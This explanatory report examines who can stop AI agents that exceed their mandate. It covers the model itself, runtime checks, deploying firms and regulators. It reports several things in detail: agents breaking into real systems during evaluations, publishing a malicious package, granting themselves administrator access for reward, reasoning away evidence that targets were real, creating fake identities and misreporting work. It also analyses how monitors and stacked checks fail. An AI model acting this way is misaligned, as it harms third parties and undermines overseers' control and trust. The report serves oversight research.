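# Who should stop an AI agent that exceeds its mandate: the model, its runtime checks, the deploying firm or the regulator

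## The four layers and what counts as exceeding a mandate

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it run code, send messages, change records and spend money as well as answer questions. People and companies give agents tasks that take hours and many separate actions, and rarely approve each action beforehand. Sometimes an agent tries to do something nobody authorised, such as deleting a colleague's files or posting on a public forum under its user's name. Who can stop it?

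Four layers could stop an AI agent that exceeds its mandate. The model may have a trained tendency to stop or ask. Software around the model may block the action while the agent works. The firm that deployed the agent may notice and withdraw its access. A regulator or court may forbid the practice or punish it afterwards. How to divide the work among these layers depends on what the agent is allowed to do, which is less obvious than it sounds.

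### What a mandate contains

An agent's mandate is what its principal (the person or organisation it works for) has asked and permitted it to do, within the limits the principal would plainly expect. It has three parts. The explicit instruction is what the principal said. The technical permission is what the agent's accounts, passwords and tools let it do. The evident purpose is why the principal wants the work done, as a sensible outsider would infer from the request and its context.

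An agent's instructions, its technical permissions and its user's expectations usually agree, but they can differ. Suppose a retailer asks an agent to find out why the nightly sales report arrives late. While reading configuration files, the agent finds a working payroll database password that an engineer left there years ago. Nobody told the agent to keep out of payroll, and the password gives it technical permission to enter. But logging in would exceed the mandate, because nobody who wants a punctual sales report would expect the agent to open the salary records. If the sales report takes its staff names from the payroll database, however, checking whether that database responds slowly may well be part of the job.

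An agent's mandate, then, can be narrower than its access. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that being able to delete files does not give an agent permission to do so. It also argues that an agent can breach its mandate without causing harm. In its opening example, Emily asks an agent which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotional emails. She has lost nothing important, but this is still a breach because she asked only for suggestions. Counting harmless breaches seems right if the aim is to stop agents in time, since a check that responds only to harm cannot prevent it.

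Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping, built 286 test tasks from them and recorded 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs. In matched pairs of tasks, they did so at similar rates whether the forbidden action caused direct harm (17.9%) or not (20.8%). Because every task came from a case in which an agent had already overstepped, 19.2% is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary office work.

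An agent can exceed its mandate by reading data as well as by taking actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised an agent through a scripted day. It distinguishes "action overreach", such as phoning the airport when nobody asked for a call, from "data overreach", such as reading bank activity to help with a trip budget. The payroll login would be data overreach even if the agent changed nothing.

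The harder problem is that principals leave most limits unstated. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on chores such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files, and collected 143 actions that fell outside the permitted scope. In 132 of these, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything its tools had returned. For instance, one request was to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit. When a request named its target, the agents almost never proposed an out-of-scope action. When it gave only a range of tickets and left out the word "my", between 31% and 75% of requests led to one, depending on the agent. After the researchers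 added a sentence stating the permitted scope, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 new runs.

That last result is a best case, because the added sentence stated the same rules that the answer key used. Some of the 132 actions also may not have exceeded a mandate, since a user who wanted everybody's stale files deleted could have typed the same request. Sometimes the mandate is unclear, and then the agent should ask.

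Lawyers have long dealt with unstated limits. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) come from a standard summary of American law on people who act for others. Under these rules, a human agent has authority for an act if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wishes it. Authority also extends to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, gives the example of a request to repair a car's brakes. The agent needs no separate permission to use a half-inch socket, but the request doesn't cover opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Ordering the necessary parts falls between the two, much closer to using the socket.

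This test of scope suits AI agents fairly well, and evident purpose is roughly what a reasonable agent would understand. It is a less certain guide to blame. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) looks to agency law for help in deciding who is liable when an AI agent exceeds its actual or implied authority, but warns against anthropomorphising the software.

Developers have started to write the idea into their own rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, limits a model acting for a user to a "scope of autonomy" that both understand. The scope sets which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (money, time, access to data) and when the model must pause for approval. The model may not act outside the scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. For example, it may advise a user on a difficult situation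 with a peer but must not message the peer on its own initiative. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to the scope of autonomy.

### Who controls each layer, what it sees and how fast it acts

The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Layer | Who controls it | What information reaches it | How quickly it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
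| Model | The developer, through training | The instructions, files and tool results in the current task | At once, before it proposes an action |
| Runtime checks | Whoever runs the software around the model: often the developer, sometimes the deploying firm | The proposed action, plus as much context as the designers pass on | Milliseconds for a fixed rule, seconds for a second model |
| Deploying firm | Its managers, engineers and security staff | Logs, alerts, complaints and knowledge of the business | Minutes to days |
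| Regulator | Agencies, courts and legislatures | Firms' reports, complaints, evidence after an incident | Weeks to years |

The model is the only layer that can decline an action before anyone else could know of it. But it has only the text of the task and whatever its tools return, so it cannot look up who owns the payroll database unless somebody has connected it to the right records. OpenAI acknowledges that a model used through the company's API cannot tell whether there is an end user distinct from the customer who built the application. The model can react at once, but its developer needs longer to correct a bad tendency because that usually requires more training. The corrected model then goes to customers with very different needs.

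A runtime check is anything outside the model that limits, reviews or blocks its actions while it is working. It can be a rule that refuses connections to certain machines, or a second model that reads each proposed command. It can catch more or less depending on what information its designers give it. In the products Yang and colleagues tested, the checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code read the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of those commands. The checker in OpenAI's Codex also read shortened results and could run its own read-only queries. A checker that never receives the retailer's configuration file can detect a login with a valid password, but not where the password came from.

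The deploying firm's staff know that payroll has nothing to do with late sales reports, and they can cancel the password, close the account or switch the agent off. But they have to notice the problem in time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) identifies a 30-minute monitoring delay as a concern in its model of an AI laboratory, and an agent could easily copy a salary table in that time. Regulators and courts almost never see individual actions, and they have power over the firm, which has to carry out their orders.

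One company can occupy several layers. A developer that tests its own model is also the deploying firm, and has probably written the runtime checks too. A small business that rents an agent may control little besides its own passwords, and Emily, managing her inbox alone, has to do the deploying firm's work without a security team. *AI Agents are not ready* counts the user, the model's provider, the surrounding platform and the tools the model calls among those who jointly steer an agent, and points out that the others may introduce preferences that conflict with the user's.

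### Safety as a hierarchy of control loops

Researchers studying industrial accidents used a similar layered model long before AI agents existed. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen drew on decades of research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory to argue that safety means keeping a hazardous process within bounds, and that people at every level of society take part in this. His diagram puts the dangerous work at the bottom and, above it, the staff, their managers, the company, the regulators and industry associations, and the government. Laws, regulations, company policies and plans pass down the hierarchy, and people at each level add local detail that the level above could not supply. Logs, operations reviews, incident reports and accident analyses pass up.

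Rasmussen applied the scheme to a truck accident that spilled oil into a drinking water supply. The snow, the narrow road and the driver's speed are near the bottom of the map. The company's transport schedule, the rules on which roads dangerous goods may use, the road maintenance budget and national transport policy are higher up. An investigator who looked only at the driver would have missed most of the places where someone could have prevented the spill.

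The levels also react at different speeds. Rasmussen observed that technology changes faster than management, and that law changes more slowly still. American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules. One response was a "general duty" clause, which requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards but leaves the method to them, as they know the work and can react faster than the regulator.

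Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed this into an account of each level as a control loop. A controller has to sense the state of the process it controls, understand that state using a model of how the process behaves, decide what to do in light of a goal, and be able to affect the process. A loop can fail even when no part is broken. For example, a thermostat beside a hot radiator works as designed but leaves the house cold.

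The retailer could fail at any of these points. It may keep no record of database logins and so sense nothing. Its security staff may receive an alert but mistake the agent for an ordinary employee. They may understand what is happening but not know who has the authority to shut the agent down. Or the only switch they can reach may also turn off the online shop, so nobody dares to use it. Rasmussen said of sensing that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." He also asked for commitment, which a thermostat does not need, because managers may have the information and the power to act and still give safety too few resources.

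Much of this carries over to AI agents. Rules pass down from legislature to firm to runtime check, and logs and incident reports pass back up. The slow layers have to act through the fast ones. For example, a regulator will not block the payroll login itself, but it can require the logging that lets the firm notice it.

Other parts of Rasmussen's diagram need changing. It separates the staff from the hazardous process, but an AI system can be both the controller and the process under control, as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues note in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). An agent with write access to its own logs could alter the reports that the levels above it depend on, which a chemical reactor cannot do. The developer is also outside the deploying firm's chain of command, so Rasmussen's separate map of the shipping industry is a closer match.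 It places designers and shipyards beside the line from shipowner to captain, and he found poor communication between the people who designed, built and operated ships. With AI agents, the developer knows how the model tends to behave and the deploying firm knows what the work is for, but neither automatically learns what the other knows.

### Three jobs and three senses of responsibility

Protecting against an errant agent involves three different jobs. Preventing an action means making the agent unable or unlikely to attempt it. Detecting it means noticing the attempt. Stopping it means ending it before the harm is done or complete. An engineer at the retailer prevents the login by removing the old password, an alert detects it, and a block on the connection stops it. Catching an action requires both detecting it and stopping it in time, so an alert at three in the morning doesn't catch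 it if nobody who could act is awake.

How much to rely on preventing accidents, and how much on stopping them once they start, depends on how predictable events are after something has gone wrong. Rasmussen reasoned that an accident in a chemical plant with multiple barriers can follow only certain paths, so engineers can plan to cut it off after it has begun. When an accident's course depends on circumstances, as in the capsizing of a car ferry, they have to remove the causes. An agent on a sealed test machine resembles the chemical plant, while one with a browser, a mailbox and company passwords is closer to the ferry. For the second agent, withholding a password it does not need is safer than relying on someone to catch the password's misuse.

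A party can also be "responsible" in three senses. It may have the task of stopping the agent, have to answer for the result, or have to pay for the harm. At the retailer, the engineer on call has the task. The head of data has to explain to the board why an old password still worked. The company compensates the employees whose salaries leaked, and perhaps tries to recover the money from the agent's developer. Someone who calls the developer responsible may mean that it should have trained the model better, that it owes the public an explanation, or that it owes damages. A person can consistently accept one of these claims and reject the others.

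A model or a runtime check can be given the task of stopping an agent, but the duties to answer to a board and pay compensation still fall on people and organisations, because software can do neither. A firm that leaves the task to the model still has to decide who is accountable when the model fails to stop the agent.

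## What the model's own dispositions can catch

To stop itself from exceeding its mandate, a model must infer what the task allows, notice evidence that it has gone further, treat that evidence as a reason to stop, and then halt or ask someone. The retailer's agent would have to work out that a question about a late sales report doesn't cover salary records, and notice that the password it found opens the payroll database. It would then have to give that fact more weight than finishing the job, and either leave the password alone or write to whoever set the task. An error at any step can let the login go ahead.

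Some of the most detailed evidence on where models fail to stop themselves from exceeding their mandate comes from accidents in 2026 at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, which it grouped into three incidents, a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems without authorisation. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed.

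The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises. The prompt set no limits on where to look for the text. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its products, so little besides their own dispositions could stop them from breaking into other people's computers.

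The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs. It couldn't solve the exercise as set, and found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually acknowledged that the company's system was real, and in all four it continued the attack.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems ran it. Early in the run it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the machines was 2026.
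- An internal research model attacked systems that it took for part of the exercise. Later it concluded that its target belonged to a real company, and it stopped.

Anthropic noted that the only model to stop was the newest, which would fit a pattern of more advanced models behaving better, but cautioned that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. It judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models arguably had good reason to think that everything they encountered was simulated.

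In September Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew that judgement. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they wrote. It now saw two faults in the models themselves: "biased reasoning", or interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the task continue, and "recklessness", or continuing a task even when this could do harm.

The same assessment disclosed a fourth incident, from a batch of transcripts that the July search had missed. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to abort the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluation software. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into a third party's system and read one person's private information. Anthropic then scanned about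 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, so the total is four incidents over seven runs.

Both of Anthropic's judgements have merit. The open connection was an operational failure, and the company still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But the connection explains only how the models could reach real systems, and what the models did there is evidence about their dispositions.

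### Where the four steps fail

To find out why the models kept going, Anthropic's researchers restarted the recorded runs from chosen points, changed what the model could see, and counted how often its behavior changed. Another AI model graded most of the results, and in the longer replays a Claude model simulated outside systems' responses. Anthropic therefore trusts the differences between conditions more than the absolute rates.

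Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but wrongly assumed that the exercise included it, because the company was reachable and had the right name. In replays, the model questioned in its reasoning who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. Asked directly whether it was authorised, it said yes in 75% of samples, but when the researchers then asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. It could evidently recognise the limits of its scope when questioned, but it almost never considered them unprompted. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, while a notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the site from about 69% to 23%. A firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

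Mythos 5 had more trouble noticing that the systems were real. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. The internal research model showed a milder version of the same bias (66% in isolation against 31% in the run). It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was not, a conclusion it reached again in 75% of replays.

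A model can notice that its actions may cause real harm without treating that as a reason to stop. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, the researchers added signs that the registry was real. These signs raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without them. In other tests, the researchers got it to admit some chance of real harm and then asked why it was continuing. It took the admission back in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. It reliably abandoned its original route only when a line in its input explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

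The last step, halting, depended heavily on how recently the model had read a reminder of its scope. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the latest thing it had read. If it had taken three more turns since then, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth. An agent can take hundreds of actions after reading its instructions, so a statement of scope at the top of the task may have much less effect by the time it is needed.

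The internal research model did halt, but the replays suggest that was lucky. When restarted from the moment it had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions is a fresh chance to stop, the model would have about a 68% chance of stopping at some point in the next 200 actions (1 − 0.945²⁰). But if a model that carries on once tends to carry on for the same reason every time, the chance could stay near 5.5% however long it runs. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The original run stopped more than 450 actions after the model had begun attacking its neighbours, too late to count as a catch.

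A model also needs a working way to end its task. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to use a command for ending an impossible task and found it broken. When Anthropic changed the instructions so that the research model could end an impossible task without penalty, the model did so in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone. This is also why the fourth incident worries Anthropic least, although the model never questioned whether it was allowed to attack the systems it entered.

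### How training can push the other way

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. A grader that checks only the result will also reward a model that exceeded its mandate to get a good result.

OpenAI found this happening when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a test copy of a social media site and set its "updated" time to a particular value. The interface had no way to do this, so the agent explored the machine, gave itself administrator access and changed the time from there. It was rewarded. According to OpenAI's technical report, rewards in cases like this can reinforce probing of out-of-scope infrastructure. When the company searched the model's written reasoning, it found that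 such probing had become more common over one of the training runs behind the model that did most of the damage.

A rise during one run doesn't prove that the rewards caused it. In something closer to an experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encourage reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, the variant attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked.

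Developers also train models to persist, which makes matters worse when a task is impossible. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation its agents were taking have never been solved by any model. These were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. The longer OpenAI let a model work, the more likely it was to join the discussion.

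A developer can train in the opposite direction by setting tasks that have a legitimate obstacle and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few such exercises and one without. The version without them was also penalized for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. It did slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but employees found it much more usable, and there was some weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic released the version without the exercises but is now "reasonably confident" that leaving them out was a mistake. A later version trained with more of the exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

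Not all of Anthropic's evidence points to rewards as the cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning became no more common as Mythos 5's training went on, and the company found no single root cause. It suspects that models trained mostly in simulations may lean towards concluding that they are in one. But the choice between the two versions shows a commercial pressure that will recur, because users notice needless questions and tasks given up too early but rarely notice the harm that a cautious model avoided.

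### Why a test made after the event is weak evidence

OpenAI also tried a remedy that needs no retraining. Its coding agent, Codex, has a production harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) and a system prompt (standing instructions) that encourages the model to stay within bounds. The agents in the incident had run with neither. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that adding both could cut attempts to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure to under 1% of the baseline rate. This fits with Anthropic's finding about reminders. A prompt cannot block actions, so to the extent that the prompt produced the improvement, the model must already have been disposed to stay in scope when told to.

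The drop to 1% of baseline deserves less weight than its size suggests. OpenAI designed the test after the incident, so the result shows that the prompt helps against a failure the company already understood. It is a poor guide to the next failure, which will probably differ in ways nobody thought to test. OpenAI also changed the harness and the prompt together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. And because the figure is relative to the baseline, many failures could remain. If a model misbehaved in half of its runs without the prompt, up to one run in 200 could still go wrong with it, and OpenAI runs evaluations by the hundred thousand.

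OpenAI also believes, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. The same caution applies to this broader claim. Its staff had left those safeguards off to measure what the models could do without them.

### Measured rates of unauthorised action

Developers now test for this behaviour before release and publish some of the results, often in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. After its incidents, Anthropic built several such tests and made them standard before release. One is a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. Another is an ordinary software task that the model cannot finish without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, the sealed environment it runs in. The table shows the share of runs in which each Claude model overstepped.

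| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The tasks are impossible by design, and an automated auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour, so the results don't estimate how often the models misbehave at work. In every capture-the-flag run with a severely harmful action, the model had also correctly written that the situation was in some way fake. Still, the columns suggest that a model does not have a single level of trustworthiness. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but took a severely harmful action in a third of the capture-the-flag runs, so a firm that saw only one of these scores could badly misjudge it.

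OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, raise a similar problem. Drawing on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. But Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reports that Astra failed the UK AI Security Institute's own simulation of the summer's incidents. The model wrote malicious code for an open-source project outside its scope and created fake identities to deceive the developers. The institute had seen similar behaviour in earlier models, documenting 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber testing, mostly by Mythos 5 and two involving GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

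Ryan Greenblatt had investigated the Hugging Face incident on OpenAI's premises, as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes. He was not encouraged by the drop to near zero, which he thought suggested "whack-a-mole", with OpenAI removing specific bad behaviours and leaving the underlying drives in place. A real improvement would also produce such a drop, so the score alone can't show whether he is right. The institute's result supports his reading, because a model that had learned to respect scope in general should have done better on a test closely related to the one it had just passed.

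The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was scrapping the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns that researchers had raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it reports its work to the user (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). The reporting fault makes the scope fault worse, because a user who gets a misleading account of the work may never learn that the agent overstepped.

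The decision is some evidence that a developer will act on tests of this kind even at a commercial cost. It also suggests that good behaviour doesn't automatically carry over between versions, so a firm that trusts an agent should test it again when the developer replaces the underlying model.

### How far to rely on the model

The best argument for relying on the model is that it is present for every action and can judge the action's purpose. A rule blocking certain addresses would have worked only if someone had listed the right companies in advance, but the research model worked out for itself that the company it had reached had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards and found that it would have flagged this run, but probably only because the model had written down the harm it was causing. For somebody like Emily, who manages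 an inbox alone, the model's judgement may be most of the protection she has.

However, a model can only act well on what it believes to be true. Anthropic told its models something false about the internet, which led to their errors. The research model backed off every time the researchers wrote into its reasoning that its target was real, but never when they wrote that the internet was simulated. The retailer's agent could make the same kind of mistake if an engineer had labelled the payroll database "staff directory". Accurate information would help, but not always enough, because Mythos 5 had plenty of it and explained it away.

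The other serious weakness is that every instance of a model has the same flaws. All four runs of Opus 4.7 made the same mistake in the exercise. If four human contractors had been given it, one might well have called to ask whether the company was really part of it. Running more copies of a model, or having a second copy approve the first one's proposals, therefore adds much less protection than the number of copies suggests. However, a developer that corrects a flaw corrects it in every instance of the new version.

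A deploying firm can make an agent more likely to stay within its mandate without changing the model. It can state the scope explicitly, repeat it shortly before risky steps, and give the agent a working way to abandon the task or reach a person. Anthropic thought in July that a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet altogether. But whoever writes that statement has to know the facts, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were connected to the internet.

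## Runtime checks and how much each added check is worth

Runtime checks sit outside the model, so they can stop an action it has already selected and won't necessarily repeat its mistakes. Firms often run several checks in a row and expect each to catch most of what the others miss. Some combinations do this, but others fall far short.

### One deletion and four checks

Suppose the retailer's agent finds that the sales report is late because the company has used up its storage allowance. To make room, the agent proposes to delete a storage volume, a virtual disk the company rents from a cloud provider, although nobody asked it to delete anything. The volume is called "reports-old" and looks abandoned, but it holds the only copy of last year's orders.

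Access limits are the first check. When a request reaches the cloud provider, software checks the agent's account, the operation and the volume, then carries out the request or refuses it. This takes no noticeable time and requires no judgement. If the retailer gave the agent an account that can read volumes but not delete them, the orders are safe even if everyone involved thinks the volume is unneeded. However, the agent also can't delete a volume when it should. Somebody then has to do it by hand or give the agent a broader permission, which it will probably still have a month later.

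An access limit also cannot distinguish a deletion that serves the task from one that doesn't, because both need the same permission. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) contrasts access control with "action control", which governs what an agent does with its tools at the moment it acts. Fixed rules, reviewing models and human approval can all provide action control.

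Chenglin Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a layer of 174 fixed rules. Each is a regular expression, a pattern that software compares with the text of the proposed action. The layer returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block, or review, which passes the decision to a person. A rule runs in milliseconds and always gives the same text the same verdict, but it checks only the text. A rule that matches any command for deleting a volume would stop the agent here, but it would also stop the agent from deleting a volume that nobody needed. The retailer could narrow the rule to a list of important volumes, but somebody would have to keep that list up to date, and nobody at the retailer remembers what "reports-old" contains.

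If the rules let the action through, a second AI model, or judge, can review it. Yang showed each judge the type of action, the tool, the content and the settings. The judge rated five kinds of risk and then chose from the same four verdicts. Some products also pass on the user's messages, which would let the judge see that the request was about a late report. Each review takes seconds and costs money, and its verdict is less repeatable than a rule's. When Yang had three judges reassess about 100 actions one at a time instead of in batches of ten, they changed 10% to 16% of their verdicts.

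In Yang's main run, the three judges raised false alarms on 4, 16 and 18 of 379 harmless actions, or roughly 1% to 5%. In a separate run, an older version of one of them raised 76 false alarms (20%). An earlier set of verdicts, recorded under the same version name but collected differently, contained only 6 false alarms. A firm therefore can't assume that its own false-alarm rate will match a published one.

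Finally, the software can hold the action until a person approves it. The person sees whatever the software displays, perhaps a one-line request to delete "reports-old", and can approve, refuse, or ask a colleague what the volume contains. The great advantage of a human reviewer is being able to ask, because nothing in the command or the task shows that the volume contains the orders. But getting an answer might take minutes if the right people are at work, or until morning if they are not.

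How well human approval works depends partly on how many false alarms the earlier checks pass on. Suppose the retailer's agents propose 10,000 actions a day, ten of which the retailer would want to stop. A reviewing model with a false-alarm rate of 4.5% would send a person about 450 harmless requests and at most those ten. At a minute each, reviewing them would take nearly eight hours, and the person should approve about 98% of them.

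Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that people who must approve every action at high volume end up rubber-stamping them, and predicts that checking a sample afterwards would catch more. This is a hypothesis, although older research on complacency among people who supervise machines supports it. Ghanem says a useful reviewer needs enough time, the evidence behind the request and the ability to do the task unaided, and should record a view before seeing the machine's verdict. A reviewer who never overrules a machine with a known error rate is not really checking its decisions. The firm can plant known faults to see how many the reviewer finds.

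Ghanem would let agents do more without approval when, among other conditions, somebody can reverse the action. If the cloud provider kept deleted volumes for 30 days, the retailer might reasonably let the agent delete "reports-old" and check a sample of deletions each week.

### When miss rates multiply

The usual case for stacking checks is a multiplication. A check's miss rate is the share of actions it should have stopped but let through. If two checks fail independently, meaning that one check's missing an action makes it no more likely that the other misses it too, the chance that both miss is the product of their miss rates. For checks with miss rates p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ:

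joint miss rate = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A rule layer that misses one bad action in ten and a reviewing model that misses one in ten would together miss one in a hundred. A third check of the same quality would cut that to one in a thousand.

Adding checks can also increase false alarms, because a single objection is enough to hold up the work. Two of Yang's judges raised false alarms on 4.7% and 4.2% of harmless actions. Together they would hold up between 4.7% of harmless actions, if their false alarms overlapped completely, and 8.9%, if they never overlapped. An extra check can cause these delays even if it catches nothing new, so it matters a great deal whether the checks' miss rates really multiply.

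*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates how much depends on whether safety techniques fail independently. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the chance is still one in ten. A single technique that fails 1% of the time would then be ten times less likely to fail than all ten combined, though it would be far less reliable than ten independent ones.

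No firm could confirm a figure like one in 10 billion by testing, since it would expect to run 10 billion trials before seeing one joint failure. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, makes this argument about safety-critical software. It concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when the required failure rates are extremely low, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify it either.

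Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques for making models safe against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as sudden jumps in capability or a tendency to deceive that emerges early in training. The three techniques that fit most easily into current practice were all vulnerable to the same five conditions. One of the three techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalised from its safety training in a dangerous way. Training models to debate each other in front of a judge and adjusting a model's internal representations directly had mostly different weaknesses from each other, which makes them a more promising pair.

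Dung and Mai call their comparison exploratory. They reasoned about how each technique could fail but did not measure how often any of them do, and they left out monitoring. Their advice still applies to runtime checks. A less reliable check can be worth more than a better one if it fails in different circumstances.

### Measuring the overlap

Yang tested the multiplication directly on 1,119 written-out agent actions, each labelled by whether a check should allow it, warn about it or block it. Yang had the rule layer and four judges assess these actions. The judges were three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The miss rates refer to the 560 actions labelled "block".

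The rule layer missed 13.4% of the actions and the Opus judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 1.4% of the actions, and they both missed 7, or 1.3%. The Haiku judge also missed 10.5%, so by the same calculation Haiku and Opus would both miss 1.1%. They both missed 29 actions, or 5.2%, nearly five times the prediction.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of layers. If n independent checks each had a miss rate of g, they would jointly miss gⁿ of the actions. Setting that equal to the observed joint miss rate and solving for n gives:

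equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the checks' separate miss rates, which for two checks is the square root of their product. For the rule layer and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or about 0.119. This gives ln(0.0125) ÷ ln(0.119) = −4.38 ÷ −2.13, or about 2.1 layers. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105, which gives ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105) = −2.96 ÷ −2.25, or about 1.3 layers.

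Two checks with independent failures score 2. Two equally accurate checks that always miss the same actions score 1, so the second adds nothing. (If one check is more accurate, the minimum is slightly higher; for the rules and Opus it is 1.06.) The score of 2.1 is not reliably above 2, because it rests on only 7 joint misses and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 2.5. The interval for the two judges, 1.2 to 1.5, is well below that range.

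The figures so far count a "review" verdict as a catch. That verdict catches nothing if nobody is available to decide, or if the reviewer lets the action through. Yang therefore scored every combination twice, once counting "review" as a catch and once counting it as a miss.

| Checks | Joint misses out of 560, if review counts as a catch | Equivalent layers | Joint misses out of 560, if it counts as a miss | Equivalent layers |
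|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.1 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.3 | 35 | 1.3 |
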